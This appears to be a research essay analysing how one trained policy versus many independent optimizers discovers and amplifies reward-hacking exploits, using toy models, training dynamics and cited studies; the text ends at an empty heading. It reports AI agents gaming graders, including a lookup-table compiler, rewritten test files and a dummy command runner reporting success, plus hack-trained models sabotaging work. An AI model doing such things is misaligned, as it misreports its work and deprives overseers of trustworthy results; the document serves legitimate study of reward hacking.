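# Many independent optimizers or one trained policy: how each exploits the same reward

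## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a mistake in the scoring, without doing the work the score should measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a computer system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but the problem also occurs outside that field. Economists describe it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target.

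Most research on reward hacking follows one AI model as it trains on one score. But often a crowd pursues the same score. Thousands of contestants submit entries to the same leaderboard, website owners adapt their pages to the same search engine, and developers run teams of AI agents against the same tests. Does such a crowd exploit different flaws in the score than a single trained model does, or more harmful ones? The answer depends on the kind of crowd and on how we measure "different" and "more harmful".

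### A coding grader and its mistakes

Suppose a developer asks an AI coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, to build a C compiler, and judges the result with automated tests. The tests are the *scorer*. Other scorers include leaderboards, search engines' ranking rules, and reward models, which are neural networks that predict which outputs people will prefer. The *proxy score* is the number the scorer gives, here the share of tests passed. The *true value* is how good the compiler is by the developer's own standard, presumably how well it compiles C programs in general. An *exploit* is a behaviour that earns a high proxy score through an error in the scorer rather than through true value.

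In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents this task and 29 others. The agents could see one suite of tests, each checking a single feature. The researchers withheld a second suite, the *held-out tests*, which combine the same features as a real user would. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers there instead of compiling anything. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup program because it selected whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

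Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The gap is 97 percentage points for the table and 10 for the genuine compiler. This gap is a useful estimate, but a wide one does not always mean a deliberate exploit. On a database task, agents wrote separate code for each type of query. The result passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the pieces could not work together. Such failures were far more common than deliberate exploits.

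An exploit need not be intentional, since a random mutation can produce one, but it must get its score because of the scorer's mistake. This excludes many cases where a test suite is merely incomplete. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the automatic tests, after adjusting for how often they rejected human patches. Some of those patches were untidy but fixed the bug, so they earned their pass from tests that did not cover tidiness. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It describes an agent that wrote seven working tests in the wrong file and got a pass it had not earned, but does not count this as reward hacking.

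Better scorers reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all probabilistic policies, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, which would make the proxy useless.

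### Training one policy

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible output. A language model is a policy over texts. *Policy gradient* training changes those probabilities over hundreds or thousands of steps. In each step, the model writes several answers to the same task, the scorer gives each answer a number, and the training program compares that number with a baseline, often the group's average. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly along the gradient of the expected score, making answers above the baseline a little more probable and answers below it a little less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists half a dozen versions, from REINFORCE, the simplest, to GRPO, which calculates its baseline from the group of answers and so doesn't need a second network to estimate it.

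Nothing in the loop separates good work from exploits. Only the score counts, and only for answers that the model happens to write.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment in which a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that hits a target, and can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. A 7-billion-parameter model was first trained on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After policy gradient training, it cheated in 96% of its answers, almost always by rewriting the test to pass everything. A 3-billion-parameter model without that preparation ended up cheating in 61% of its answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. Each policy settled on one family of exploit, and the two families were different. This is the basic reason to suspect that many optimizers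 behave differently from one, though the models differed in both size and preparation, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

### Three things that people call a population

A *population* is a set of optimizers or candidate solutions evaluated by the same scorer. Researchers use the word for at least three arrangements, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

In an *evolution strategy*, the population consists of copies of a single model, each with small random changes to its parameters. The method moves the model's parameters towards the changes that score well, and it produces one policy however many copies it uses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes this as repeated refinement of one set of parameters, with the copies serving only to show which way to go. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied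 the method to language models with billions of parameters and reported less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning.

Independent searchers each run their own search without seeing the others' work, and somebody keeps the best result. Restarts of a program from different random seeds fit this description, as do contest teams that keep their methods secret. The simplest version is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from one model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Independence does not guarantee variety. *ATLAS* (2026) reports 1,000 searches, each from a different seed, for the experiment that would best tell two learning algorithms apart. When the searches were split into ten groups of 100, the winners of all ten groups were versions of the same design. That design was a legitimate optimum, not an exploit, but if a scorer had one conspicuous mistake, independent searchers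 could well converge on it in the same way.

Some optimizers can see, copy or compete with one another. Websites compete for the same few places at the top of a results page. Coding agents on a team can read each other's work, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) treats cheating as something that spreads from one agent to another. In such cases, the number of optimizers is a poor guide to the number of separate searches, because one optimizer's discovery may reach all the others.

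### Different or worse: four measurements

*Coverage* is how many distinct exploits a search finds. Measuring it requires a rule for deciding when two exploits are the same and, if possible, a list to check them against. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had such a list in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes, then counted how many of the later repairs matched a strategy that the AI had found. Coverage can stay low even when an optimizer exploits the reward repeatedly. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on training models to catch other AI agents breaking company policies, found that one training method could keep returning to a few rewarding violations without covering more of the policies.

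*Severity* is how much true value is lost when an exploit is used. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a yardstick for a whole policy, which counts as reward hacking only if optimization leaves its true reward below that of the base policy. Severity is easy to overstate when nobody carries the exploit out. In tests by Liu and colleagues on historical regulations, an AI judge rated strategies from a population search called EvoPrompt 2.9 out of 4 for severity and 1.9 for feasibility. Strategies from policy gradient training scored 1.9 for severity and 2.8 for feasibility. Liu and colleagues attribute EvoPrompt's high severity ratings to invented details.

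*Prevalence* is the share of outputs, or of optimizers, that use an exploit. Attempts and successes need separate counts. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 60 of 700 programs written by a trained model contained a hacking pattern, mostly memorized sample answers. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct solution. By the definition above, there were many attempted exploits but no successful ones.

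*Time to discovery* is the number of scored samples before an exploit first appears. It can be much shorter than the time the exploit takes to become common. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes a system for finding and repairing software flaws, shows this lag for legitimate solutions. In many training runs, the best score in a group reached the maximum well before the group's average began to rise.

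All four measurements depend on recognizing an exploit. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares held-out tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files. The judges did very well on clear cases, and held-out tests added little. That result comes from coding problems and may not hold for scorers whose mistakes are harder to see.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The most important condition to match is the total number of scored samples. If a hundred searchers take 1,000 samples each, the single policy should get 100,000. Otherwise the population may score higher merely because it took more samples.

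Some researchers instead measure the amount of optimization by *KL divergence*, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here in nats. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so even 60,000 draws give only about 10 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain in score, and they advise against comparing different methods by it. Counting samples is also imperfect, since a training step takes more computation than a draw, but it does measure how often each method used the scorer.

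The starting model also matters. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models directly on their puzzle, two learned to cheat and six did not. A population of eight different models therefore has better coverage than eight copies of one model, because its models differ. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), on a population search for better training algorithms, describes a stricter setup in which every candidate starts from the same weights and none can change the evaluator.

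Both sides should also get the same feedback. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and in every run of one task from another collection. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could see the full scoring code in the second collection, though the tasks there were also harder. Liu and colleagues matched the number of samples but not the feedback. Their policy gradient runs received a growing list of loopholes already found and closed, while best-of-n drew all its samples in one pass without the list. Policy gradient training recovered 61% of the historical repairs and best-of-n 54%. The list alone cannot explain the lead, because a third method that used such a list but never updated the model's weights recovered only 43%. On a set of fictional regulations, best-of-n led with 61% to policy gradient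 training's 52%.

Finally, the scorer should either stay fixed or change in the same way for all the systems being compared. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates adaptation to an unchanged scorer from adaptation to a scorer that people repair. Repairs inflate coverage because they force a search to move from the exploit it has been using to another one.

Even with all of this equal, one run on each side proves little. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that results differed more between training runs than between the reward designs it compared, and argues for counting runs rather than individual answers. The fair procedure is to repeat the single-policy run and average the results, because pooling the exploits from ten such runs would turn them into a population of restarts.

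### A toy example

In a small example with made-up numbers, a model answers a programming task in one of four ways. Each answer's base probability is the chance of getting it on a single draw, before any optimization.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy score | True value | Average draws until it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.9898999 | 0.7 | 1 | about 1 |
| Exploit A | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 |
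| Exploit B | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Exploit C | 0.0000001 | 1.0 | −1 | 10,000,000 |

Honest work scores only 0.7 because some tests are hard, as they were for the genuine compiler. Exploit A might be a working program with a few test answers written into it, and B a lookup table. C could be a program that reports a perfect result and damages the developer's files, which is worse than handing in nothing. Compared with honest work, true value is 0.5 lower for A, 0.9 lower for B and 2 lower for C. Before any optimization, the average proxy score is about 0.702 and the average true value is about 0.995.

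The example makes two simplifications. First, honest work cannot improve, so optimization can only do harm, whereas Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise at first and fall later. Second, the rarest exploit has both the highest score and the worst effect, which favours the view that more search is more dangerous. Scorers need not follow this pattern. In Wahi's five-answer example, the scorer's biggest mistake is to overrate a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time. True value then falls from the start of optimization, and finding the exploit doesn't require many optimizers.

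## How a single policy gradient finds and amplifies an exploit

The model in the toy example initially does honest work in about 99 of every 100 answers. It learns only from answers it writes, so the effect of training on each of the three exploits depends on how often the exploit appears and how large an update it produces when it does.

### The update

The REINFORCE method changes the model's parameters after each sampled answer by

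$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here y is the sampled answer, and π_θ(y) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives that answer. The proxy score is r(y), and b is the baseline. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(y) points in the direction where a small change in the parameters raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The learning rate η sets the step size.

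### One policy as a population of outputs

Suppose the policy is only a table, with one adjustable number z_i, called a logit, for each output i. The probability p_i is then e^{z_i} divided by the sum of the same expression over all outputs. The *natural* policy gradient is a variant that measures a step by how far it moves the probabilities, not by how far it moves the parameters. For a table, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, write it, each logit simply grows at a rate equal to its output's score. The probabilities then obey

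$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe how the shares of competing types change in a population. A type's share grows when its payoff is above the population's average, just as an output's probability grows when its score is above the policy's average. So a single policy is a population under selection, with outputs rather than optimizers as its members. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) builds a training algorithm on this connection.

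The equation contains selection but no mutation, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. A language model is less restricted than a table of probabilities because its outputs share parameters, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. Khalifa and colleagues saw this kind of transfer when they tested their puzzle-trained models on ordinary programming problems. One model's hacking rate on those problems rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after.

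Under the replicator equation, the ratio of two behaviors' probabilities grows exponentially at a rate equal to the difference in their scores. In the toy example, exploit A scores 0.2 more than honest work but starts 99 times rarer, so it becomes equally likely after ln(99)/0.2, or about 23 time units, where one unit is the number of steps it takes for the learning rates to add up to 1. Exploit B scores only 0.05 more than A and starts 100 times rarer, so it takes ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 units, to become as likely as A. Exploit C passes B after about 138 units. A's probability peaks at roughly 90% and B's at 61%. With exact gradients and enough time, a single policy therefore shifts from A to B to C, the most harmful of the three.

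Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, demonstrated such selection in a simple case with a real language model. They fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions rewarded only correct answers, and the model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same. Rewarding Alice's correct answers had also reinforced her refusals. Rewarding an exploit could reinforce unrewarded habits in the same way.

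### Why rare exploits fall further behind

The ordinary gradient, without the natural gradient's correction, moves each logit at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The extra factor p_i makes a large difference for rare outputs. At the start of the toy example, A's logit rises about 80 times as fast as B's because the model writes A 100 times as often. B therefore falls behind A despite its higher score. A takes about 270 time units to overtake honest work, compared with 23 under the replicator equation. By then B is about 1,000 times rarer than A, and it keeps falling behind for a long time afterwards. B takes more than ten million units to catch up. This calculation assumes exact gradients, so the delay is not due to bad luck in sampling.

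*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes the process as a feedback loop in which the more common outcome gets the larger update and so becomes even more common. Barzdukas and colleagues prove a related result for outputs that tie for the best score. If one of them starts out more likely than the others, its lead grows as long as some worse output remains.

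The same factor slows a policy down when the scorer changes. Hennes and colleagues describe a guessing game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The ordinary gradient reacts slowly to the switch because by then the policy hardly ever plays what has become the right option. A discrete version of the replicator equation adapts much faster. Repairing a scorer puts a policy in a similar position, because the policy's best remaining exploit may be one it has nearly stopped producing.

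### How sampling can lock in an early exploit

A real training run samples a limited number of answers. Suppose a run has 200 steps with 256 answers each, for a total of 51,200. If the base policy stayed unchanged, it would produce A about 512 times. It would have a 99.4% chance of producing B at least once, but only a 0.5% chance of producing C. How long C would take to overtake B doesn't matter in most runs, because they would never sample C.

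But the policy changes during training. B first appears after 10,000 answers on average, around step 39, when A has already had about 100 chances to earn a reward. If A comes to dominate the policy's answers before B's probability has risen much, B may become so rare that the remaining samples miss it. At a probability of one in ten million, B would be as hard to find as C was at the start.

Mei and colleagues show that this lock-in can be permanent. They analyse a natural gradient that learns from one sampled option at a time, without a baseline. An option sampled several times in a row can gain so much probability that the chance of drawing anything else shrinks exponentially. The expected number of future draws of other options is then finite, and with some probability the policy never draws another option again. This can happen with any option, including the worst. Under the ordinary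 gradient, the chance of drawing something else shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The policy therefore keeps sampling the other options and converges to the best one, but slowly. They prove that a broad class of methods faces this trade-off between the speed of convergence and the certainty of reaching the best option.

Their remedy is to train several times independently and keep the best run. If half of all runs settled on a lower-scoring option, all ten of ten runs would do so only about once in a thousand times. But the "best" run is the one with the highest proxy score, so when an exploit scores highest, restarts make it more likely that a run finds it. They would still do little to uncover an exploit like C, which each run would probably miss.

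GRPO partly counteracts lock-in because it divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the spread of scores in the group. In a group of seven As and one B, B gets a normalized advantage of about 2.5, however small its lead in score over A. If the policy still samples B, GRPO can amplify it quickly.

### What a KL penalty changes

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, and it has a known optimum:

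$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an exact identity behind this result: any other policy falls short of the best achievable objective by β times its KL divergence from π*. For a table, the formula also matches the replicator equation stopped at time 1/β. A weaker penalty therefore has the same effect on the optimum as longer selection. The toy example gives these optimal policies:

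| β | Honest work | Exploit A | Exploit B | Exploit C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 88.7% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | below 0.001% | 37.0% | 54.9% | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% | −1.00 |

Every exploit keeps some probability at every setting, but at β = 0.001 the probability of B is about 10⁻¹⁹, too low for B ever to be sampled in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the nonzero probabilities that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a single answer. This is true only in the strict sense that no probability reaches zero.

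In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity. With a weak penalty, small differences in score become large differences in probability. They also point out that two answers with equal scores keep the ratio they had in the base model, so weakening the penalty does not raise the rarer one's share relative to the other. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss to the direction in which the KL divergence compares the two distributions, which favours settling on one good region over covering several. On GX-Chen and colleagues' account, the direction matters less than the strength of the penalty and the gaps between scores. The toy table supports them, since its optimum spreads over three exploits at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.001.

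The formula describes where training would end if it reached the optimum. A run that never samples C cannot move towards it, whatever the value of β.

### Lost diversity in trained language models

The theory predicts that a trained policy will produce fewer kinds of answer than its base model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a common symptom: reinforcement learning raises the chance that a single attempt is correct but often lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts is. If exploits behave like correct solutions, a sample from the trained policy should contain fewer distinct exploits than a sample of the same size from the base model, though many more of its answers would use an exploit.

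Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found a more drastic form of this. They trained models from two families with five recipes, including GRPO with and without a KL penalty. In each, accuracy fell sharply after a period of apparent success. They trace the fall to the policy losing all but one way of solving a problem, and prove that training concentrates on one strategy with high probability, under assumptions about the learning rate and the length of answers. The experiments show how narrow a policy can become, but they concern legitimate methods of solving mathematics and coding problems, so they do not show which exploit a policy would keep.

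A change in how the algorithm assigns credit can preserve variety. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's score by how often the outcome appears in its group, which cancels the advantage of being common. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while their version covered all four. The same change would presumably help a policy keep several exploits as well as several honest solutions.

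Liu and colleagues provide the clearest exception to narrowing. In their policy gradient runs on historical regulations, the policy explored several kinds of loophole and tended to rediscover them in the order lawmakers had closed them. Their training kept a growing list of closed loopholes, so an exploit that succeeded early stopped earning reward. The result therefore does not contradict lock-in on a fixed scorer.

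### Which exploit wins, and when

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the toy example. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 of these patterns. Before training, they measured how often the starting policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per step gives the pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewards it should earn in a step at the start of training.

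The untrained model produced these patterns too rarely for training to pick them up. In a control run, only 5 of 76,800 answers contained one, and no exploit took hold. Lyu and colleagues therefore mixed the patterns into a short round of fine-tuning, in different amounts. Exploits then took hold in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In these 36 runs, no pattern with an exposure below about 1.9 rewards per step took hold. With batches of 256 answers, exploit A in the toy example would start above that threshold, at about 2.3 rewards per step, and B would start below it, at 0.02. The threshold is specific to this set-up, but the comparison shows how much a hundredfold difference in base probability can matter.

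The first exploit to take hold did not always last. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The pattern with the higher exposure always took hold first. This was the better-accepted pattern in two runs and the more common one in four. In three of those four, the better-accepted pattern later replaced the more common one, although its exposure before training had been only about 0.9 to 1.5. The replicator equation predicts such a takeover once the common pattern has raised the average reward. In the fourth run, the better-accepted pattern had already vanished from the model's answers, and the first exploit remained in place.

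Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded answer in its group of eight. GRPO gives such an answer a normalized advantage of about 2.5. If six of the eight answers earn a reward, each gets about 0.5.

A higher starting rate of hacking does not reliably lead to an earlier takeover when the training set-up also changes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset than others that hacked less. Onset came earlier with more samples per problem, and also when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. These findings are compatible with Lyu's result, which ranks rival exploits within one run and doesn't compare different policies under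 different training set-ups.

Deng and colleagues also measured how much luck affects when hacking begins. They ran each of eight recipes ten times, changing only the random seed, and used five of the runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The average error was 24%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an error of 11%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports large differences in when hacking began and how fast it grew, but its experiments also differed in the scorer's planted bias.

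Once an exploit is common, a policy gradient can amplify it quickly and consistently. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), fine-tuning first brought the share of hacked answers to 56%. GRPO then raised it to 98% after only 320 more sampled answers, while correct answers fell from 31% to 2%. All five seeds moved in the same direction. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, reports many attempts in which models learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. This contrast suggests that whether training finds an exploit is usually less certain than whether it amplifies one.

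### Exploits in more realistic coding tasks

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, dealt with the discovery problem. They told a model about certain hacks, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its own production training. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious people in unrelated tests. If that result is general, an exploit can do harm beyond the bad answers it produces, because training on it can change how the model behaves elsewhere.

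Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. One run learned to hack and later stopped. When the models knew of the hacks only from documents, two learned to hack with both random seeds and the other two with neither. Bad behaviour outside the training tasks was less consistent than in Anthropic's study. Two seeds of the same model had misalignment rates of 65% and 39% on one test.

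In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave their two models no advance information about hacks and used a more varied set of coding tasks than Anthropic had. Both models found exploits during training, though they favoured different ones, and neither showed much misbehaviour beyond reward hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest several possible reasons why their result differs from Anthropic's, including the absence of documents about hacks and the variety of their tasks, but they did not isolate the cause.

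Their models also kept a wider range of exploits than the toy example would suggest. They overwrote tests, copied expected outputs, and faked compression by storing the data in a file. A language model's probabilities depend on the task, so selection can favour different exploits on different kinds of task. Yudelson and Ivanov had varied the tests so that no single trick would work everywhere, but both models found one that did. They replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. This exploit was not yet the most common one when training ended, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have become so in a longer run.

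## How many distinct exploits independent searchers find

Biologists who survey rainforest insects catch the common species repeatedly and use statistics to estimate how many rare ones they have missed. The same methods work for exploits if each scored answer counts as one catch and each kind of exploit as a species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these statistics to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it misbehave.

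### Exploits as species

Suppose a searcher draws N answers independently, and exploit i has the same probability p_i on every draw. The chance that all N draws miss it is (1 − p_i)^N, so the expected number of distinct exploits in the sample is

$$S(N) = \sum_i \big[1 - (1 - p_i)^N\big]$$

With 51,200 draws from the untrained model in the toy example, exploit A contributes 1 to this sum, B 0.994 and C 0.005, for a total of almost exactly 2. A hundred times as many draws would raise the total only to 2.4.

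The formula requires probabilities that stay fixed. They stay fixed in best-of-n and for searchers that never learn from their scores, but they change as a policy trains.

In practice nobody knows the values of p_i. The Good-Turing estimate avoids the problem by using the exploits that have turned up exactly once. If there are f₁ of them among N answers, the chance that the next answer contains an exploit not yet seen is about

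$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{N}$$

An exploit seen only once could easily have been missed, so a sample with many such exploits has probably missed others. If 51,200 answers contained three exploits that appeared once each, the chance of a new one on the next draw would be about three in 51,200, or 0.006%. In a real case from Böhme, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library and recorded the path each input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of taking a new path. After 24 hours, the estimated chance was below one in a million.

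Estimating how many species exist in total is harder. In the same test, a formula based on how many paths had been seen once and how many twice gave an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. One likely reason the estimate changed so much is that this fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that led somewhere interesting, so its probability of reaching each path keeps changing, as a policy's probabilities do in training.

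The Good-Turing estimate has two weaknesses when applied to reward hacking. First, it measures how often something new will appear, but not how harmful it will be. In the toy example, 51,200 draws would typically contain A and B more than once each and C not at all. Because no exploit would have been seen exactly once, the estimate would be zero, even though C, the worst exploit, was still undiscovered. Second, as Böhme mentions in a footnote, the estimate covers only the inputs that the fuzzer being used can generate. Similarly, a developer who samples from one model until nothing new appears has learned little about what a different model might find.

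### More searchers or different searchers

Dividing the 51,200 draws among a hundred restarts of the same model, 512 each, leaves the chance of finding C at 0.5%. The probability that every draw misses C is (1 − 0.0000001)^51,200 whether one searcher makes the draws or a hundred do.

Now suppose the hundred searchers start from different models, and ten of those models produce C with probability 0.0001. These ten make 5,120 draws between them, and the chance that at least one searcher finds C rises to about 40%. With the original model alone, reaching 40% would take about a hundred times as many draws.

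| Who searches | Total draws | Chance of finding C |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 51,200 | 0.5% |
| A hundred restarts of that model | 51,200 | 0.5% |
| A hundred restarts of that model | 5,120,000 | 40% |
| A hundred models, ten of them prone to C | 51,200 | 40% |
| One of those hundred models, picked at random | 51,200 | 10% |

The last row shows how spreading the draws over all hundred models protects the search against an unlucky pick. A model prone to C would almost certainly find it with the whole budget, but a randomly picked model has only a one in ten chance of being prone to it. Spreading the draws can have an even larger effect on coverage. If each of the hundred models had one exploit that no other model ever produced, with probability 0.0001, together they would find about five of these exploits with 51,200 draws. A single model with the same budget could find at most one.

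Restarts of one model have an advantage over a single long training run, which might stop producing B once most of its answers used A. With batches of 256 answers, each restart would complete only two training steps, so its answers would still resemble the base model's, and about five of the hundred restarts would produce B. But those five would end before training could make B more common.

### Fuzzers and bug hunters

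How quickly new discoveries slow down in practice depends on how the probabilities p_i are spread. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this slowdown with two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by compressing the recorded times, so that two machines did in 30 minutes what one had done in an hour. Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new vulnerabilities found. Extra machines were much more effective at finding the same vulnerabilities faster, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute to match what one machine found in almost six hours. Real gains should be smaller, because the calculation ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines.

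The toy example is similar, since B is a hundred times rarer than A, and C is a thousand times rarer than B. If real exploits differ this much in rarity, adding identical searchers will mostly speed up the discovery of exploits that one searcher would have found anyway.

Human bug hunters seem to do better. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programs on HackerOne, where organizations pay outside researchers to report security flaws. The number of rewarded bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. Identical searchers drawing from a fixed stock of bugs could not produce this result, because under the species formula, doubling the draws at most doubles the expected number of discoveries and usually increases it by much less.

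Maillart and colleagues attribute the result to diversity among researchers. In their account, each researcher finds the bugs that suit their skills and habits of thought, then stops finding new ones, and others have to find the rest. Maillart and colleagues recommend that organizations put more effort into recruiting new researchers than into keeping those who have already done well.

Another possible explanation is that the exponent comes from comparing different programs, and a large, famous company probably has both more researchers and more software for them to examine. Maillart and colleagues found that organizations with more popular websites received more reports. Bug hunters also have a reason to look where others haven't, since bounty programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. A fixed scorer rewards an exploit every time, no matter how many optimizers have already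 found it. Even a very diverse population of optimizers might therefore show less variety than a bug bounty does.

Fuzzing offers a more controlled test of diversity. *EnFuzz* (2018) describes a system that runs several different fuzzers side by side. The system found more unique bugs than any one of them did alone with the same computing resources. The fuzzers also passed useful inputs to one another, so some of the gain may have come from cooperation.

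Recent comparisons of AI systems that look for vulnerabilities suggest even greater variety, but low overlap can be misleading. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a study by the security vendor Echo, which gave three models from different companies the same code from three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

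Three identical searchers could have produced this low overlap, so it does not by itself show that the models are diverse. The three models made 143 discoveries in total, or about 48 each. If the code contained 300 equally findable issues and each searcher found a random 48, about 100 issues would turn up once, 19 twice and one three times. Real flaws are not equally easy to find, so identical searchers would probably overlap more than this. Still, a low overlap between models is informative only when compared with the overlap between repeated runs of one model.

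*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) provides better evidence. Over six months, Google used both a conventional fuzzer and a system based on language models to look for vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The fuzzer found 37 and the language-model system found 45, with a 25% overlap. This kind of comparison tends to understate overlap, so Google's Project Zero team ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of roughly 60%. Even on the higher estimate, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two methods, though a fuzzer and a language model differ far more than two language models do.

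### Four models trained on the same flawed grader

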